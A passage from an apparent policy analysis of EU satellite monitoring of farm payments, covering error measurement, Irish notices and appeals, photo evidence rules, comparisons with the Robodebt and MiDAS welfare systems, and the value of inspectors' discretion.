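Misses are particularly hard to measure because they are few and hidden among all the approved parcels. If the country in the example rechecked 1,000 random parcels, again an invented number, it could expect to find about 29 false alarms but only two misses. About one time in seven, it would find no misses and might conclude that the system catches everything. To find around twenty misses, it would have to recheck 10,000 parcels. Sampling flagged and approved parcels separately would save some effort, because a small sample of flagged parcels would be enough to measure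 false alarms, but measuring misses would still require checking thousands of approved parcels.

The recheck is also an imperfect standard for judging the software. A detailed image from June shows whether there is a barn in the field, but not when in August the farmer mowed. For rules with dates, the person rechecking may use the same series of satellite images as the software and may make the same mistakes.

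Each country tests its own system because, according to the 2022 preamble, the assessment is meant to help countries find weaknesses early and fix them. But a country that reports large errors makes trouble for itself. The Brussels Times' *Annual audit of errors in EU spending starts discharge procedure* reports that Tony Murphy, the president of the European Court of Auditors, has complained that national audit authorities failed to detect many errors the Court later found. His complaint was mainly about regional development funds, so it doesn't show that farm agencies test themselves badly, but it does suggest that somebody outside the country should recheck part of the sample.

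### A shrinking test

The assessment, which began in 2023, estimated how often the whole control system got payments wrong. Under the European Commission's 2022 rules, countries had to recheck all the conditions of every area-based payment on the sampled parcels, including conditions that satellites can't see. They had to count every wrong decision, whether it came from the AMS or from another source, such as an inspector. This often required visiting farms, including farms where nobody suspected a breach.

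The Commission soon started to cut these visits. In April 2024, slides by two of its officials, *Latest policy developments on simplification* (Dyja and Angelopoulos, 2024), listed a change in the assessment method to "significantly reduce the number of on-farm visits" among the measures already completed.

In December 2025 the European Parliament and the Council adopted Regulation (EU) 2025/2649, which merged countries' separate assessments of the register of farm parcels, the online application system and the AMS into one. The three systems overlap, since a wrong field boundary in the register also causes errors in the other two. The 2022 rules already required countries to use the same sample of parcels for the AMS and for measuring areas in the application system, to avoid counting an area twice if it had both a measurement error and a wrong decision. The merged assessment still has a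 separate list of checks for each system, so the merger by itself removed little testing.

The change for claim year 2026 narrowed the assessment further. Countries now recheck only monitorable conditions, so the assessment leaves out any payment without them. The 2022 text gave visits and images equal standing, but the European Commission now puts images first and allows visits "when needed".

The European Commission explained its reasons in a memorandum attached to the version of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 21.1.2026* (2026) that it sent to national governments. It wanted fewer farm visits, less work for everyone involved and a test with the same scope as the system being tested. The last reason is a good one. If a farmer sprays a field illegally and nobody notices, that isn't evidence that the mowing software is faulty, and mixing the two makes the assessment less informative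 about either. The old assessment also partly repeated inspectors' existing work on the other conditions.

The European Commission's *Commission delivers further CAP simplification up to €215 million for farmers* (2026) adds that countries can now combine corrective work on the three systems. Farmers might save up to €215 million a year from the whole package, which includes many unrelated changes, and the announcement doesn't give the assessment's share of that figure. The public consultation on the change drew only six replies, from two farmers' associations, one non-governmental organisation and three citizens, and nearly all welcomed it.

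The drawback is that the assessment no longer measures how often payments go wrong because of conditions that satellites can't check. According to the European Commission, information on those conditions will come from the countries' own controls. But if a country picked the inspected farms by risk, the results won't be representative. Inspections also detect breaches by farmers, not errors in the country's own decisions, which it could find by rechecking a random sample of them.

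The 2026 change also gives countries a questionable incentive to classify difficult conditions as non-monitorable. Countries could already leave such conditions out of the AMS, and now errors on those conditions no longer count in the assessment either. The reports for 2024 and 2026 have to verify that the AMS covered every condition considered monitorable, but that doesn't help much if a country wrongly classified a condition as non-monitorable.

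The later version of the text still lets a country count the assessment towards its general duty to control payments, on the ground that the sample gives enough assurance about the conditions of each payment. That was reasonable when the sample covered all the conditions, but it now covers only the monitorable ones. If a payment has one monitorable condition and three others, the sample covers a quarter of them.

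The narrower test is probably a better test of the satellites, and it spares farmers some visits. But the Commission could have got most of that benefit by requiring two figures, one for monitorable conditions and one for the rest, with a smaller sample for the second. That would still have meant some visits to farms that had done nothing wrong, which the Commission was trying to avoid.

### How much money goes out wrongly

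The error rate reported in newspapers comes from the European Court of Auditors, which tests a random sample of payments from the EU budget each year and estimates the share of spending that contained errors. *The devil in the details* (Apelblat, 2026) reports that the Court's estimate for agriculture and the environment rose from 2.6% in 2024 to 3.9% in 2025. The estimate for 2023 was 2.2%, and all three are above the 2% threshold at which the Court considers errors material. For the whole EU budget, the 2025 estimate was 3.8%.

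Apelblat's report gives no confidence interval for the farm figure. The European Court of Auditors' *2024 EU audit in brief* estimates the level of error for the whole 2024 budget at 3.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 4.6%. An estimate for farm spending alone rests on fewer payments, so its interval may well be wider. Even if it were only one percentage point either way, the ranges would be 1.6–3.6% for 2024 and 2.9–4.9% for 2025, which overlap, so some of the increase may be chance. The Court also changed how it quantifies procurement errors for 2025, but this slightly lowered its overall estimate, so it can't explain a rise.

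The Court's heading covers much more than the payments the AMS monitors, so the increase isn't a sign that the satellites are failing. In 2024 the main problems included mistakes by administrations, ineligible costs and projects, and farmers who didn't keep environmental commitments. Satellites can help check some of those commitments, but they can't show whether a farmer bought an eligible tractor.

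The farm spending best suited to satellite checks already had a low error rate. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors counted direct payments to farmers, except those for eco-schemes (voluntary environmental practices), in the part of the budget with an error below 2%. That part had also been below 2% in previous years. There was never much wrongly paid basic income support for the AMS to find, so even a perfect system could hardly have changed the Court's headline error figure.

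The European Court of Auditors' estimated error rate doesn't include farmers who lose money through a false alarm. The Court defines an error as money paid out although the conditions for payment weren't met, whether the recipient or the authorities were at fault. A missed breach can therefore raise the error rate, but a wrongly refused payment leaves it unchanged because no money goes out. An agency that wanted a better result from the auditors could set its software to flag more parcels. It would catch a few more breaches, and the error rate wouldn't include the additional farmers it wrongly turned down.

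## Handling unclear results, corrections and appeals

The auditors' error rate doesn't count payments that an agency wrongly refuses, so it is up to the farmer to get the mistake corrected. Most disputes should be settled before a refusal, because the agency has to warn the farmer first and allow changes to the claim. Ireland is a good place to study this procedure because members of parliament and the farming press regularly ask the agriculture department for figures.

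### From a red parcel to a decision

Irish farmers agree to satellite monitoring when they apply online for Basic Income Support for Sustainability (BISS), the country's basic payment. The paying agency, the Department of Agriculture, Food and the Marine, starts with errors it can find without satellites, such as two farmers claiming the same land. In 2026 it expected to notify about 4,600 farms of such errors and gave them until 22 June to respond, according to its *Opportunity to correct BISS applications without penalty* (2026).

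The department sends notices based on the satellite results in three rounds. The first, in late June, covers possible artificial surfaces, such as a new shed or farm road, and farmers have 14 days to respond. The second, in mid-July, covers crops that differ from the declaration and land that shows no sign of farming. The third, in mid-August, also covers missing crops of winter bird food, which some farmers grow under an environmental scheme. For 2026, Agriland's *Nearly 1,500 AMS notifications issued to farmers* (2026) gives 1 September as the deadline for both later rounds. A farmer who gets a notice in mid-August therefore has about two weeks to respond, at a busy time of year.

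In Ireland, only red parcels lead to a notice, so farmers with yellow parcels, the inconclusive ones, don't hear about the doubt. The agriculture minister told the Oireachtas (2023), Ireland's parliament, that the department would also pay on yellow parcels. EU law requires agencies to tell farmers about breaches but lets each country decide whether to tell them about inconclusive results. Ireland's choice avoids much of the follow-up work that agencies feared in the auditors' survey, but it means the department also pays on any yellow parcels that are in breach.

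The notice appears in the farmer's online account, and farmers who signed up for alerts also get a text message. An adviser who filed the claim gets the notice too. The farmer can accept the finding, reject it or withdraw the parcel from the claim, but can reply only once, according to the Irish Farmers Journal (2025). Anyone who rejects a finding has to send a geotagged photo through the department's app, AgriSnap. In 2024, farmers had to send one even if they accepted a finding about crops. If the photo doesn't settle the question, an inspector visits the field, with up to 48 hours' notice.

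A written answer in the Oireachtas (2023) gives the dates in one farmer's case. The department sent the notice on 14 September 2023 and received a reply with a photo on 21 September. Officials couldn't decide from the photo, so an inspector visited on 6 October. On 24 October, forty days after the notice, the department still hadn't told the farmer the result, and any payment had to wait until the case was closed.

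The farmer can correct the claim without penalty until the deadline, which must fall at least 15 days before the first payment. The agency may also make the correction itself, but under the European Commission's rules it must then tell the farmer and let them object. The right to correct ends if the agency announces an on-the-spot check.

"Without penalty" applies only to the current year's claim. If the satellites detect a shed, the department also checks images from previous years. If the shed was already there, the department reduces the payments for those years and may add a penalty. Accepting a finding can therefore cost a farmer much more than this year's payment for a small patch of ground.

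### How many of the notices were right

The department notified 9,197 farmers between June and September 2023, the first year of compulsory monitoring, according to Agriland (2023). It sent over 5,800 notices in 2024 and 5,589 in 2025. There are more than 120,000 claimants, so these figures amount to nearly 8% of them in the first year and about 5% in each of the next two, although some farmers may have received notices in more than one round. The old system inspected about the same share, but a text message about one field is much milder than an inspection of the whole farm.

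Farmers' replies give some idea of how often the software was right. They accepted 84% of the findings about artificial surfaces in June 2024, according to Agriland's *3,165 farmers receive satellite inspection notifications* (2024). They disputed findings about crops much more often. Agriland's *How many AMS notifications were sent for incorrect crops?* (2024) reports that the department sent 3,341 notices about possible wrong crops between July and September 2024, of which farmers accepted 43% and rejected 53%.

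The farmers supported their rejections with 1,416 photos. The department accepted 76% of these, or about 1,080, so by its own judgement at least 32% of the crop notices were false alarms. The remaining 340 or so photos were inconclusive, so inspectors had to visit the parcels. When the minister gave the figures, the inspectors had not finished, but they had found that 29% of those parcels had a different crop from the one declared. If the farmers were right about all the others, the share of false alarms would rise to about 39%.

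Even that figure could be too low, because a farmer whose payment doesn't depend on the crop may accept a wrong finding to end the matter. But the software also detected many real errors, most of which a 5% sample would have missed.

The minister said that the system was performing "to a very high standard". That claim is defensible if a notice is only a question, because a compliant farmer can answer a false alarm by walking to the field with a phone. If each notice had led directly to a payment cut, the same software would have wrongly penalised more than a thousand farmers or fields in one summer.

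Of the 4,823 farmers the department notified in July and August 2024, 349 didn't reply, according to Agriland's *DAFM* (2024). Not replying carries no penalty in itself, but the payment may be late, and the department may reduce it if it concludes that the parcel doesn't qualify. In September 2024 the department couldn't yet give the number of penalties that resulted from satellite checks. Without that number, outsiders can't work out how many of the farmers who didn't reply lost money, or whether they had broken a rule.

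### Reviews and appeals

In Ireland, a farmer who disagrees with a decision can ask the department for an internal review and then appeal to the Agriculture Appeals Office, an independent body set up in 2002. Under the older inspection system, the farmer had three months to appeal after the review, and could complain to the Ombudsman if the Appeals Office had acted unfairly. The law also allows appeals to the High Court.

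The Oireachtas' *Agriculture Schemes* (2025) includes a case in which a member of parliament asked about a farmer's penalty and whether the department made allowances for minor discrepancies. The farmer had requested a review in December 2024. The department sent a detailed reply on 15 January, upheld the penalty and informed the farmer of the right to appeal. In the answer, the minister didn't name the scheme or say whether the department made allowances for minor discrepancies.

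The table shows how appeals have changed over time. An appeal counts as successful if the Appeals Office allowed it at least in part or the department changed its own decision.

| Year | Appeals received, all schemes | Appeals about the basic payment | Successful, of all cases closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 809 | 143 | 37% |
| 2022 | 635 | 122 | 44% |
| 2023 | 624 | 106 | 48% |
| 2024 | 483 | 67 | 43% |
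| 2025 | 417 | 65 | 34% |

The totals for 2021 and 2022 come from Agriland's *More appeals submitted over BEAM & BPS than any other schemes* (2023), those for 2023 from Agriland's *One third of scheme appeals in 2023 related to BPS and SCEP* (2024), and the 2024 figures from Agriland's *Farm scheme appeals down by over a fifth in 2024* (2025). The 2025 figures come from McCárthaigh's *Two-thirds of farmers fail to overturn decisions on agriculture supports* (2026).

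The Appeals Office partly credits early correction for the drop. In its view, online applications help farmers find and fix errors before anyone decides on the claim. The Irish Farmers' Association, in its statement *Fully Functional Agricultural Appeals Mechanism Needed Urgently*, also takes the drop as a sign that many of the early checks work well.

But appeals were already falling before 2023. The 2021 peak was unusual, because appeals about a single beef-breeding scheme jumped from 19 to 238 that year. Basic payment appeals fell by 15% in 2022, 13% in 2023 and 37% in 2024. The sharper drop in 2024 fits the idea that monitoring helped, but that year's figure of 67 covers only the new BISS payment. The office was still closing appeals about the previous payment in 2024, so it may have received a few new ones about that payment too.

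The success rates are an even weaker test of the satellites, since most appeals don't concern satellite monitoring. In 2025 a scheme for beef herds drew the most appeals, at 142, and another 61 concerned investment grants. One farmer lost a grant appeal because the work was paid for from an account held jointly with a spouse who farmed separately. Among basic payment appeals that reached a decision, farmers won at least in part in 58 of 124 cases in 2023 and 25 of 56 in 2024, so the rate barely changed.

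Only 80 of the 488 appeals closed in 2025 succeeded in full. In another 69, the department revised its own decision after the appeal made it look again at something it had got wrong or judged too strictly. Farmers who lost could ask the office's director to review the decision, and the director changed 8 of 20. These cases are few and come from farmers who felt strongly enough to continue, but they suggest that a second independent look is worthwhile. A law of October 2024 transfers these reviews to a new panel, which was still not operating at the end of 2025.

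Appeals are also slow compared with the monitoring. In 2025, the office took an average of 80 days to close a case once the internal review was over. A farmer who gets a notice in August and needs an inspection, a review and an appeal could easily still be waiting for the money the following spring.

Low numbers of appeals may also leave out some mistakes, because a farmer who accepts a wrong finding, or withdraws a field that did qualify, gets no adverse decision to appeal. Withdrawals, at least, seem to be rare. In 2023, farmers withdrew only 36 parcels in response to the notices.

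### Fewer penalties, but more to prove

Farmers have the right to correct a claim late in the season because the reasoning behind enforcement has changed. The European Commission explains in recital 8 of the 2022 regulation, part of the reasoning that precedes the binding articles, that "the deterrent effect of sanctions is not necessary" where the authorities check all beneficiaries of a payment.

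Sample checks need sanctions because they miss most ineligible claims. Suppose a farmer can gain €100 a year by claiming a strip of land that doesn't qualify, and inspectors check one farm in twenty. On average, the farmer is caught once in twenty years and keeps the €100 in the other nineteen. To cancel out that gain, the penalty would have to be €1,900, on top of the lost payment. Few people would accept such a fine for an error on a map, so the old system must have relied partly on farmers' honesty. If the agency detects the strip every year, it only has to refuse the €100.

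The argument holds only to the extent that checking every farmer catches every false claim. A farmer who expects the satellites to miss a false claim loses nothing by making it. But for honest mistakes, the change is clearly an improvement. The agency can now point out a wrong boundary in July and the farmer can correct it, whereas under the old system an inspector who found it in October had to treat it as a breach.

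Article 10(5) of the same regulation is much stricter about conditions that only a geotagged photo can show. If the farmer doesn't send one, the country must treat the condition as not met.

The move to satellite monitoring shifted the burden of proof. Under the old inspections, a farmer lost money if the inspector found something wrong. With satellite checks on basic income support, the farmer gets paid if nothing in the data contradicts the claim. If a condition can only be checked by photo, a missing photo is enough for the farmer to lose money, even without any sign of a breach.

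Suppose a scheme pays €200 for a strip of flowers too narrow for the satellites to monitor. A farmer sows it on time, forgets to photograph it and ploughs it in after the season. Under the old rules, an inspector would probably not have come, and the farmer would have been paid. Under Article 10(5), the farmer gets nothing, although the work was done and no one suspects otherwise. The law doesn't count the refusal as a sanction, but the farmer is €200 worse off, the same as if fined that amount.

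The rule is defensible, since people who apply for public money usually have to show that they are entitled to it, and a photo takes less time than an inspector's visit. Without photos, the alternative for such conditions is sample checks, which miss most breaches. But nobody can photograph in October what was growing in June, so a missed photo can't be replaced later the way a lost receipt often can. A fair version of the rule would need reminders while the evidence still exists and another way to prove compliance for people whose phone or connection failed. A similar rule would be easier to justify for AI developers, who have technical staff and can store logs automatically.

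### The photo target that never took effect

Ireland introduced geotagged photos as an option for farmers in 2018, and the Commission expected other countries to make much more use of them. Photos would save field visits and could show things that satellites couldn't. That is why there is a target to monitor, by 1 January 2027, at least 70% of the payment schemes with conditions that can be checked with photos but not satellites.

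Farmers' protests across Europe in early 2024 put pressure on the European Commission to cut paperwork. From 7 March to 8 April it ran an online survey on administrative burdens, which drew 26,886 replies, 87% from people who identified as farmers. Half the respondents who applied for CAP support didn't use a mobile device to send photos, and about half of those who did reported problems. According to the Commission, they found sending photos time-consuming or difficult, or complained that nobody told them whether the photo was accurate enough.

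These figures are weaker than they look. The respondents chose to take part, and they were about 0.3% of the EU's roughly 10 million farmers. Foote (2024), in *What the EU farmers survey tells us*, reports that the Commission advertised the survey through national authorities, farmers' organisations and social media. Julian Rode, a researcher at the Helmholtz Centre for Environmental Research, thought the number of replies was decent for an EU survey but warned that recruiting farmers this way could skew the replies. Guy Pe'er, an ecologist at the same centre, objected to the phrase "burden imposed" in questions about the rules and pointed out that the Commission had published its simplification plans on 15 March, while farmers were still filling in the survey.

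Another problem is that farmers who hadn't used a phone for photos weren't necessarily unable to, since many may never have received a request. The more useful finding is that half of the farmers who had tried it had trouble, which is a lot for a tool that countries were meant to rely on by 2027. Irish farmers did get used to it to some extent. In 2023, only 36% of notices led to a reply with a photo. In July and August 2024, when the department required a photo with every reply, 76% of the farmers who replied sent one.

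The Commission published a draft in June 2024 that dropped the 70% target. National representatives backed it in July, and it became law in September. In the amending regulation, the Commission cites the first year's experience and the difficulties farmers had raised. The target had never applied to anyone, because countries still had more than two years to meet it.

The amendment didn't change the sentence about missing photos in Article 10(5), but that sentence lost most of its effect because countries could now decide whether to monitor photo-only conditions.

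Authorities kept asking farmers for photos to clear up doubtful satellite results. The European Commission's *Study on simplification and administrative burden for farmers* (2025) found that applying for aid was the most burdensome step for every type of beneficiary. This was partly because of burdensome follow-up, which often involved satellite monitoring and photo requests. The study combined its survey with 298 farmer interviews and many others with officials and advisers. All the interviewed farmers had taken part in the survey, so the interviews don't correct for its self-selected sample.

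### Farms with many small plots

Two farms can receive the same payment but face very different amounts of follow-up. Suppose each claims 10 hectares, one as two large fields and the other as forty quarter-hectare plots, and the system gives unclear results for 2% of large fields and 20% of small plots each year (both rates are invented). If the agency asks for a photo for each unclear result, the first farmer can expect one request every 25 years and the second about eight a year.

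Something like this seems to have happened in the Italian hills, according to Ilaria Potenza's commentary for ARC2020. Farms in Tuscany and Marche often have irregular plots of a few tenths of a hectare between patches of woodland. Hedges, shadows and mixed crops lead to many "indeterminate outcomes", and farmers then have to photograph many plots, sometimes several times a year. In Emilia-Romagna the extra work slowed payments and strained regional offices. Basilicata and Sicily also reported significantly more unclear cases.

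Many of the affected farmers have poor internet connections or old phones, and some rely on their local cooperative for help. Agea, Italy's main paying agency, has prepared guidance on how to send photos and ask for a reassessment. Farmers' associations asked for more flexible criteria so that farms wouldn't lose money over technical irregularities.

Slovenia's authorities objected that mountains and persistent cloud make it impossible to reach the minimum number of satellite observations everywhere, so farmers can get unclear results because of the weather.

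Potenza's article gives no figures for how much extra work these farms do or how many lost money. The pattern is plausible, though, because small plots are hard to judge with 10-metre pixels. The Commission's 2024 relief for small farms doesn't help much here. It exempts farms under 10 hectares from checks and penalties under "conditionality", the basic environmental and other rules attached to payments, but the AMS still has to judge whether their land qualifies.

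Paying on yellow parcels, as Ireland does, would spare hill farms most of these requests, but it would weaken checks on the land where satellites perform worst. A country with few unclear parcels can easily accept that. Italy might hardly check some areas, so its agency would probably want to inspect a random sample of the yellow parcels instead of asking every farmer for photos.

### When a mismatch became a debt

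Welfare systems in Australia and Michigan used software in a similar way to find claims that didn't match other records. In both, the authorities treated a mismatch as proof that the claim was wrong unless the person could explain it.

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services pursued alleged welfare overpayments through a scheme popularly known as Robodebt. People on unemployment or student benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and higher earnings reduced their payments. The tax office had only total earnings, often for a whole year. The department's software divided each total evenly between the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported.

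Averaging a year's income across fortnights gives the wrong result for anyone with irregular work. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Their yearly total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the thirteen fortnights on benefits.

The department asked people to explain such differences. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that were sometimes years old, it used the average to calculate a debt. Previously, its staff had often checked with employers. This change moved the burden of proof to the recipient, as Article 10(5) did for farmers, but in this case the department was reclaiming money that people had spent long ago.

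In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was unlawful. The following year it promised to refund repayments on about 470,000 debts that relied wholly or partly on averaging. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, he said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of that. Some of these people had probably been overpaid, but averaging couldn't show who or by how much. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

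Michigan's unemployment agency went further and let its software, MiDAS, issue fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. When employers' records didn't match a claim, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud. The agency then demanded the money back plus a penalty of four times the amount, and it could take the debt out of wages and tax refunds.

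The agency later reviewed these decisions and found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the software had made alone were wrong. Of another 22,589 in which staff had some part, 44% were wrong. Human involvement may explain the difference, but the cases that reached staff may also have been different. Either way, having a person somewhere in the process was not enough of a safeguard. The state eventually agreed to pay US$20 million to settle a class action.

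At least 32% of the Irish crop notices were false alarms, but the farm system still has a better record than the Michigan and Australian systems, mainly because of how it handles mismatches. The Irish department asks about the current season before it pays, when the crop is often still in the field. If the photo is unclear, it sends an inspector at its own expense. Michigan often asked about benefits it had already paid and treated silence as evidence of fraud. In Australia, people had to find records that their former employers could have supplied much more easily.

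EU countries also have to recheck a sample of their system's decisions every year. Checking a few hundred randomly chosen averaged debts against real payslips would have exposed Robodebt's flaw before the department sent hundreds of thousands of demands. Farmers who correct a mistake in time pay no penalty, whereas MiDAS claimants faced fourfold penalties, mostly for mistakes they hadn't made.

The Irish rules are weakest where they resemble the two welfare systems. A farmer who doesn't reply may lose money without anyone confirming a breach, and the department can reclaim payments from earlier years. The farmer then depends on the review and the appeal.

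Appeals did little to stop Robodebt. From 2017, members of an Australian tribunal set aside debts based on averaging. The department didn't appeal against these decisions, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. Each decision therefore helped only one person, and the department kept using averaging until late 2019. Farmers' organisations could complain about the photo target on behalf of all farmers, and the Commission withdrew it more than two years before the deadline.

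## Deciding which judgements stay with human inspectors

In Michigan, many fraud findings were wrong even when staff were involved. A person in the process helps only if they can see something the software can't detect and have the power to act on it. Farm inspectors often meet both conditions.

Suppose an inspector visits a dairy farm to check that the farmer has left a strip of grass along a stream. The strip is there, but the inspector also notices a broken pipe leaking slurry into the water. In one corner the strip is half a metre too narrow because the bank has collapsed, and a sensible inspector might let that go. The farmer has also misunderstood the rule, and five minutes of explanation may prevent a breach next year. An official may have chosen this farm for a visit after remembering earlier trouble there.

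Monitoring software tests only the conditions its designers chose, and it can't tell a collapsed bank from a careless farmer.

### From the official to the designer

Officials have "discretion" when the rules leave them some freedom to decide. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) follow the handling of speeding fines and student grants in the Netherlands and argue that computers moved this discretion to other people rather than abolishing it.

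Until 1990, a Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could give a warning instead of a ticket. If the driver didn't pay the fine, a public prosecutor reviewed the case and could reduce the amount, for example because a traffic sign had been missing. Under the system that began in 1990, cameras photograph the number plate and a central agency's computers send out a fixed fine. Prosecutors lost the power to reduce it for a missing sign, and nobody looks at the circumstances unless the driver appeals. Decisions on student grants were also automated. By the early 1980s, officials mostly just accepted or rejected the computer's proposal, and after a new law in 1986 they typed in forms and the computer decided.

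The designers of such systems have to interpret the law in place of officials, defining vague terms and turning rules into steps that a computer can follow. The designers of the student-grant software had to choose one reading of the rules on travel expenses, and a court later rejected that reading. A designer's mistake affects every case the system handles, not just the cases one official would have decided.

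The AMS has many settings of this kind.

| Question | Inspector on the farm | Area monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Has the farmer mown the meadow? | Looks at the grass | Designers choose how far the vegetation index must fall, and between which dates |
| Is the evidence good enough? | Decides case by case | The agency chooses the probability it needs for a green or red result |
| Is the plot too small to judge? | Can walk round it | The agency chooses a minimum number of pixels |
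| Does the farmer need more time? | Can listen to the reason | The agency sets one deadline for everybody, such as Ireland's 14 days for the first round of notices |

An inspector standing in a waterlogged meadow can see why the farmer hasn't mown it, while satellite data show only that the grass is uncut. Governments can deal with this in advance. The *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), adopted in December 2025, allows temporary exceptions to the basic environmental standards attached to payments if weather, plant disease or pests prevent farmers from complying. The exceptions must be limited to the farmers or areas affected. That works for a flooded valley, where a ministry can mark the affected area on a map, but a farmer who was in hospital during the mowing season still needs an official to consider the individual case.

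Bovens and Zouridis therefore recommended hardship clauses, which let an agency depart from its standard rule when the result would be plainly unjust. They also wanted agencies to publish their decision rules and parliaments to review them. The Irish procedure offers some of this protection, since a farmer can reject a finding and send a photo. But while a photo can show that the software got the crop wrong, it can't show why the farmer sowed late.

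Designers also decide which cases a person sees. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), which updates the argument, describes the Dutch tax authority, where computers decided about 90% of 11 million yearly returns and fraud-risk rules selected the rest for officials. Similarly, in Ireland only red parcels lead to questions, so the setting that separates yellow from red also determines whether anybody looks at a field.

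Such settings can become hard to find. The Dutch tax and child-benefit systems had grown over many years, and even IT experts couldn't separate the decision rules from the rest of the process. Ministers and managers still formally control the designers' work, and Zouridis and colleagues also cite research in which inspectors with computerised systems kept some discretion. So the shift isn't complete, but a minister who signs off a monitoring system probably doesn't know the probability at which it marks a parcel red.

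Bovens and Zouridis cite a Dutch study in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when software fully supported them. Most of the errors came in cases the software only partly covered, because officials relied on it too much. So an official judging an unclear parcel should perhaps look at the photo before seeing the software's most likely classification.

### An experiment with factory inspections

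The best evidence on the value of inspectors' own choices comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. The state's pollution regulator can close a plant, cut off its electricity or water, or make it install equipment, but it has far too few inspectors for the number of plants. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a test in which inspections increased but the regulator couldn't choose where the extra ones went.

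The trial covered 960 highly polluting plants in three districts, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. The researchers randomly assigned 481 plants to a treatment group and 479 to a comparison group. Each treatment plant was due an inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each of the other three quarters, or about three inspections a year. The official rules already prescribed that number as a minimum, and the trial paid for the extra work. Teams of one engineer and one scientist from the regulator did the inspections.

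Plants in the treatment group got more than twice as many inspections as the others, but their compliance improved only slightly. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than those the regulator chose. When the regulator chose freely, it inspected half of all plants less than once a year, but might make ten visits a year to those it expected to be the dirtiest.

The trial changed both the number of inspections and who chose the plants. To separate these effects, Duflo and colleagues built a model of a regulator that has a rough idea of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most. They used the trial to estimate the model's key numbers, then simulated other policies. In the simulation, inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

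They also found that the regulator's information about pollution was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. This is consistent with the first finding, because even rough information can help a lot in choosing which plants to inspect. Suppose 10 of 100 plants are heavy polluters. A random inspection has a one in ten chance of finding one. If the regulator can narrow the search to 33 plants that include all ten, the chance rises to about three in ten, although most visits still go to plants that aren't heavy polluters.

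The factor of three is a model's estimate, and no group of plants in the trial received extra inspections chosen by the regulator. It also depends on the setting. Gujarat had a few extreme polluters worth finding, and the regulator could get to know 960 plants. Ireland has 120,000 farms, too many for an official to know, and most breaches there are small and scattered, so there may be less to gain from choosing well which farms to inspect.

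The trial also didn't compare people with sensors, because both kinds of inspection sent people to the plant and differed only in how the plant was chosen. If anything, the result supports combining inspectors with sensors, since better data would help the regulator choose where to send inspectors. A paying agency already has much better information about mowing in every field than any official could remember, but it has almost none about spraying, so an inspector's hunch about a farm could matter much more there.

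Without the random inspections, nobody could have measured how well the regulator chose whom to inspect. Regulators think they know who is breaking the rules, but only a comparison with random inspections can show whether they are right.

### Why people took discretion away

Officials have also used their discretion badly. Before the Netherlands automated its student grants, officials sometimes gave women less than men because women could sew their own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for their own education. The same officials sometimes phoned students to ask how they were getting on. Both the kindness and the prejudice depended on officials knowing their students personally.

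In *Digital discretion*, Busch and Henriksen reviewed 44 articles on using computers to replace or steer officials' judgement, and found a similar trade-off. The practice can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones. Roughly, people are treated more equally, but the official or computer deciding their case understands them less.

Corruption is another risk. Gujarat also required plants to hire and pay outside firms to audit them. This encouraged auditors to underreport pollution, according to 3ie, an organisation that supports impact evaluations. In a trial, auditors were randomly assigned to plants, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and had some of their work rechecked on site. False reports of compliance fell by 80% and the plants polluted less. The trial combined the three changes, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

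These were private auditors, so the result is weak evidence of how often public inspectors take bribes. But it suggests that an agency could let experienced staff choose which farms to visit and then draw lots for who goes. The agency would still use the staff's local knowledge, and a farmer would be unlikely to get the same friendly inspector every year.

When software does the checking, it is harder for individual farmers to bribe their way past it. But someone who can change a setting can favour thousands of farms at once, and the change may look like a technical adjustment.

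### What farmers say about inspectors

In the European Commission's 2025 study of administrative burden, summarised in its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), farmers complained that inspections involved duplicate checks, unclear rules and inflexible enforcement, such as sanctions for minor violations. They also said that inspectors' behaviour and apparent competence could make the experience better or worse.

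These are the perceptions of farmers who chose to reply, and most predate the EU's 2024 relief. But much of the complaint about minor violations must concern human inspectors. A visit can be as rigid as software if the rules oblige the inspector to report every shortfall, or if the inspector fears that an auditor will question an omission. A verifier that wants inspectors to overlook minor violations has to say so in writing and protect those who do.

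The study put the average on-the-spot check at 8.8 working hours. At the old rate of one farm in twenty each year, that averages under half an hour per farm per year, compared with 56 hours for preparing and submitting aid applications. Some farms face checks from several authorities, but time alone can hardly explain why inspections weigh so heavily on farmers. Farmers probably dread spending a whole day with a stranger who can cut their income, even if it rarely happens.

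The remedies participating farmers proposed included both more support from inspectors in place of strict enforcement and more remote sensing so that fewer inspectors would come.

### The field checks that remain

Countries still have to make on-the-spot checks for payment conditions that satellites can't show, such as limits on spraying. Article 72 of the amended control law doesn't specify how many, and it allows remote checks. Since 2023 each country has had to design and pay for these checks itself. The Commission bought detailed satellite images for countries and supplied common technical specifications only until the end of the 2022 season, according to guidance by Åstrand and colleagues. How thoroughly a country looks for illegal spraying therefore depends largely on the country.

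Every year, countries must check at least 1% of the farmers and other recipients that the conditionality standards cover. They pick the sample by a risk analysis that includes some random selection, and since the 2025 law they can decide which risk factors to use.

Inspecting 1% of farms is a very weak deterrent. At the old rate of one farm in twenty, a penalty had to be €1,900 to cancel a gain of €100 a year. At 1%, it would have to be €9,900. The risk analysis raises the chance of inspection for suspicious farms and lowers it for the rest.

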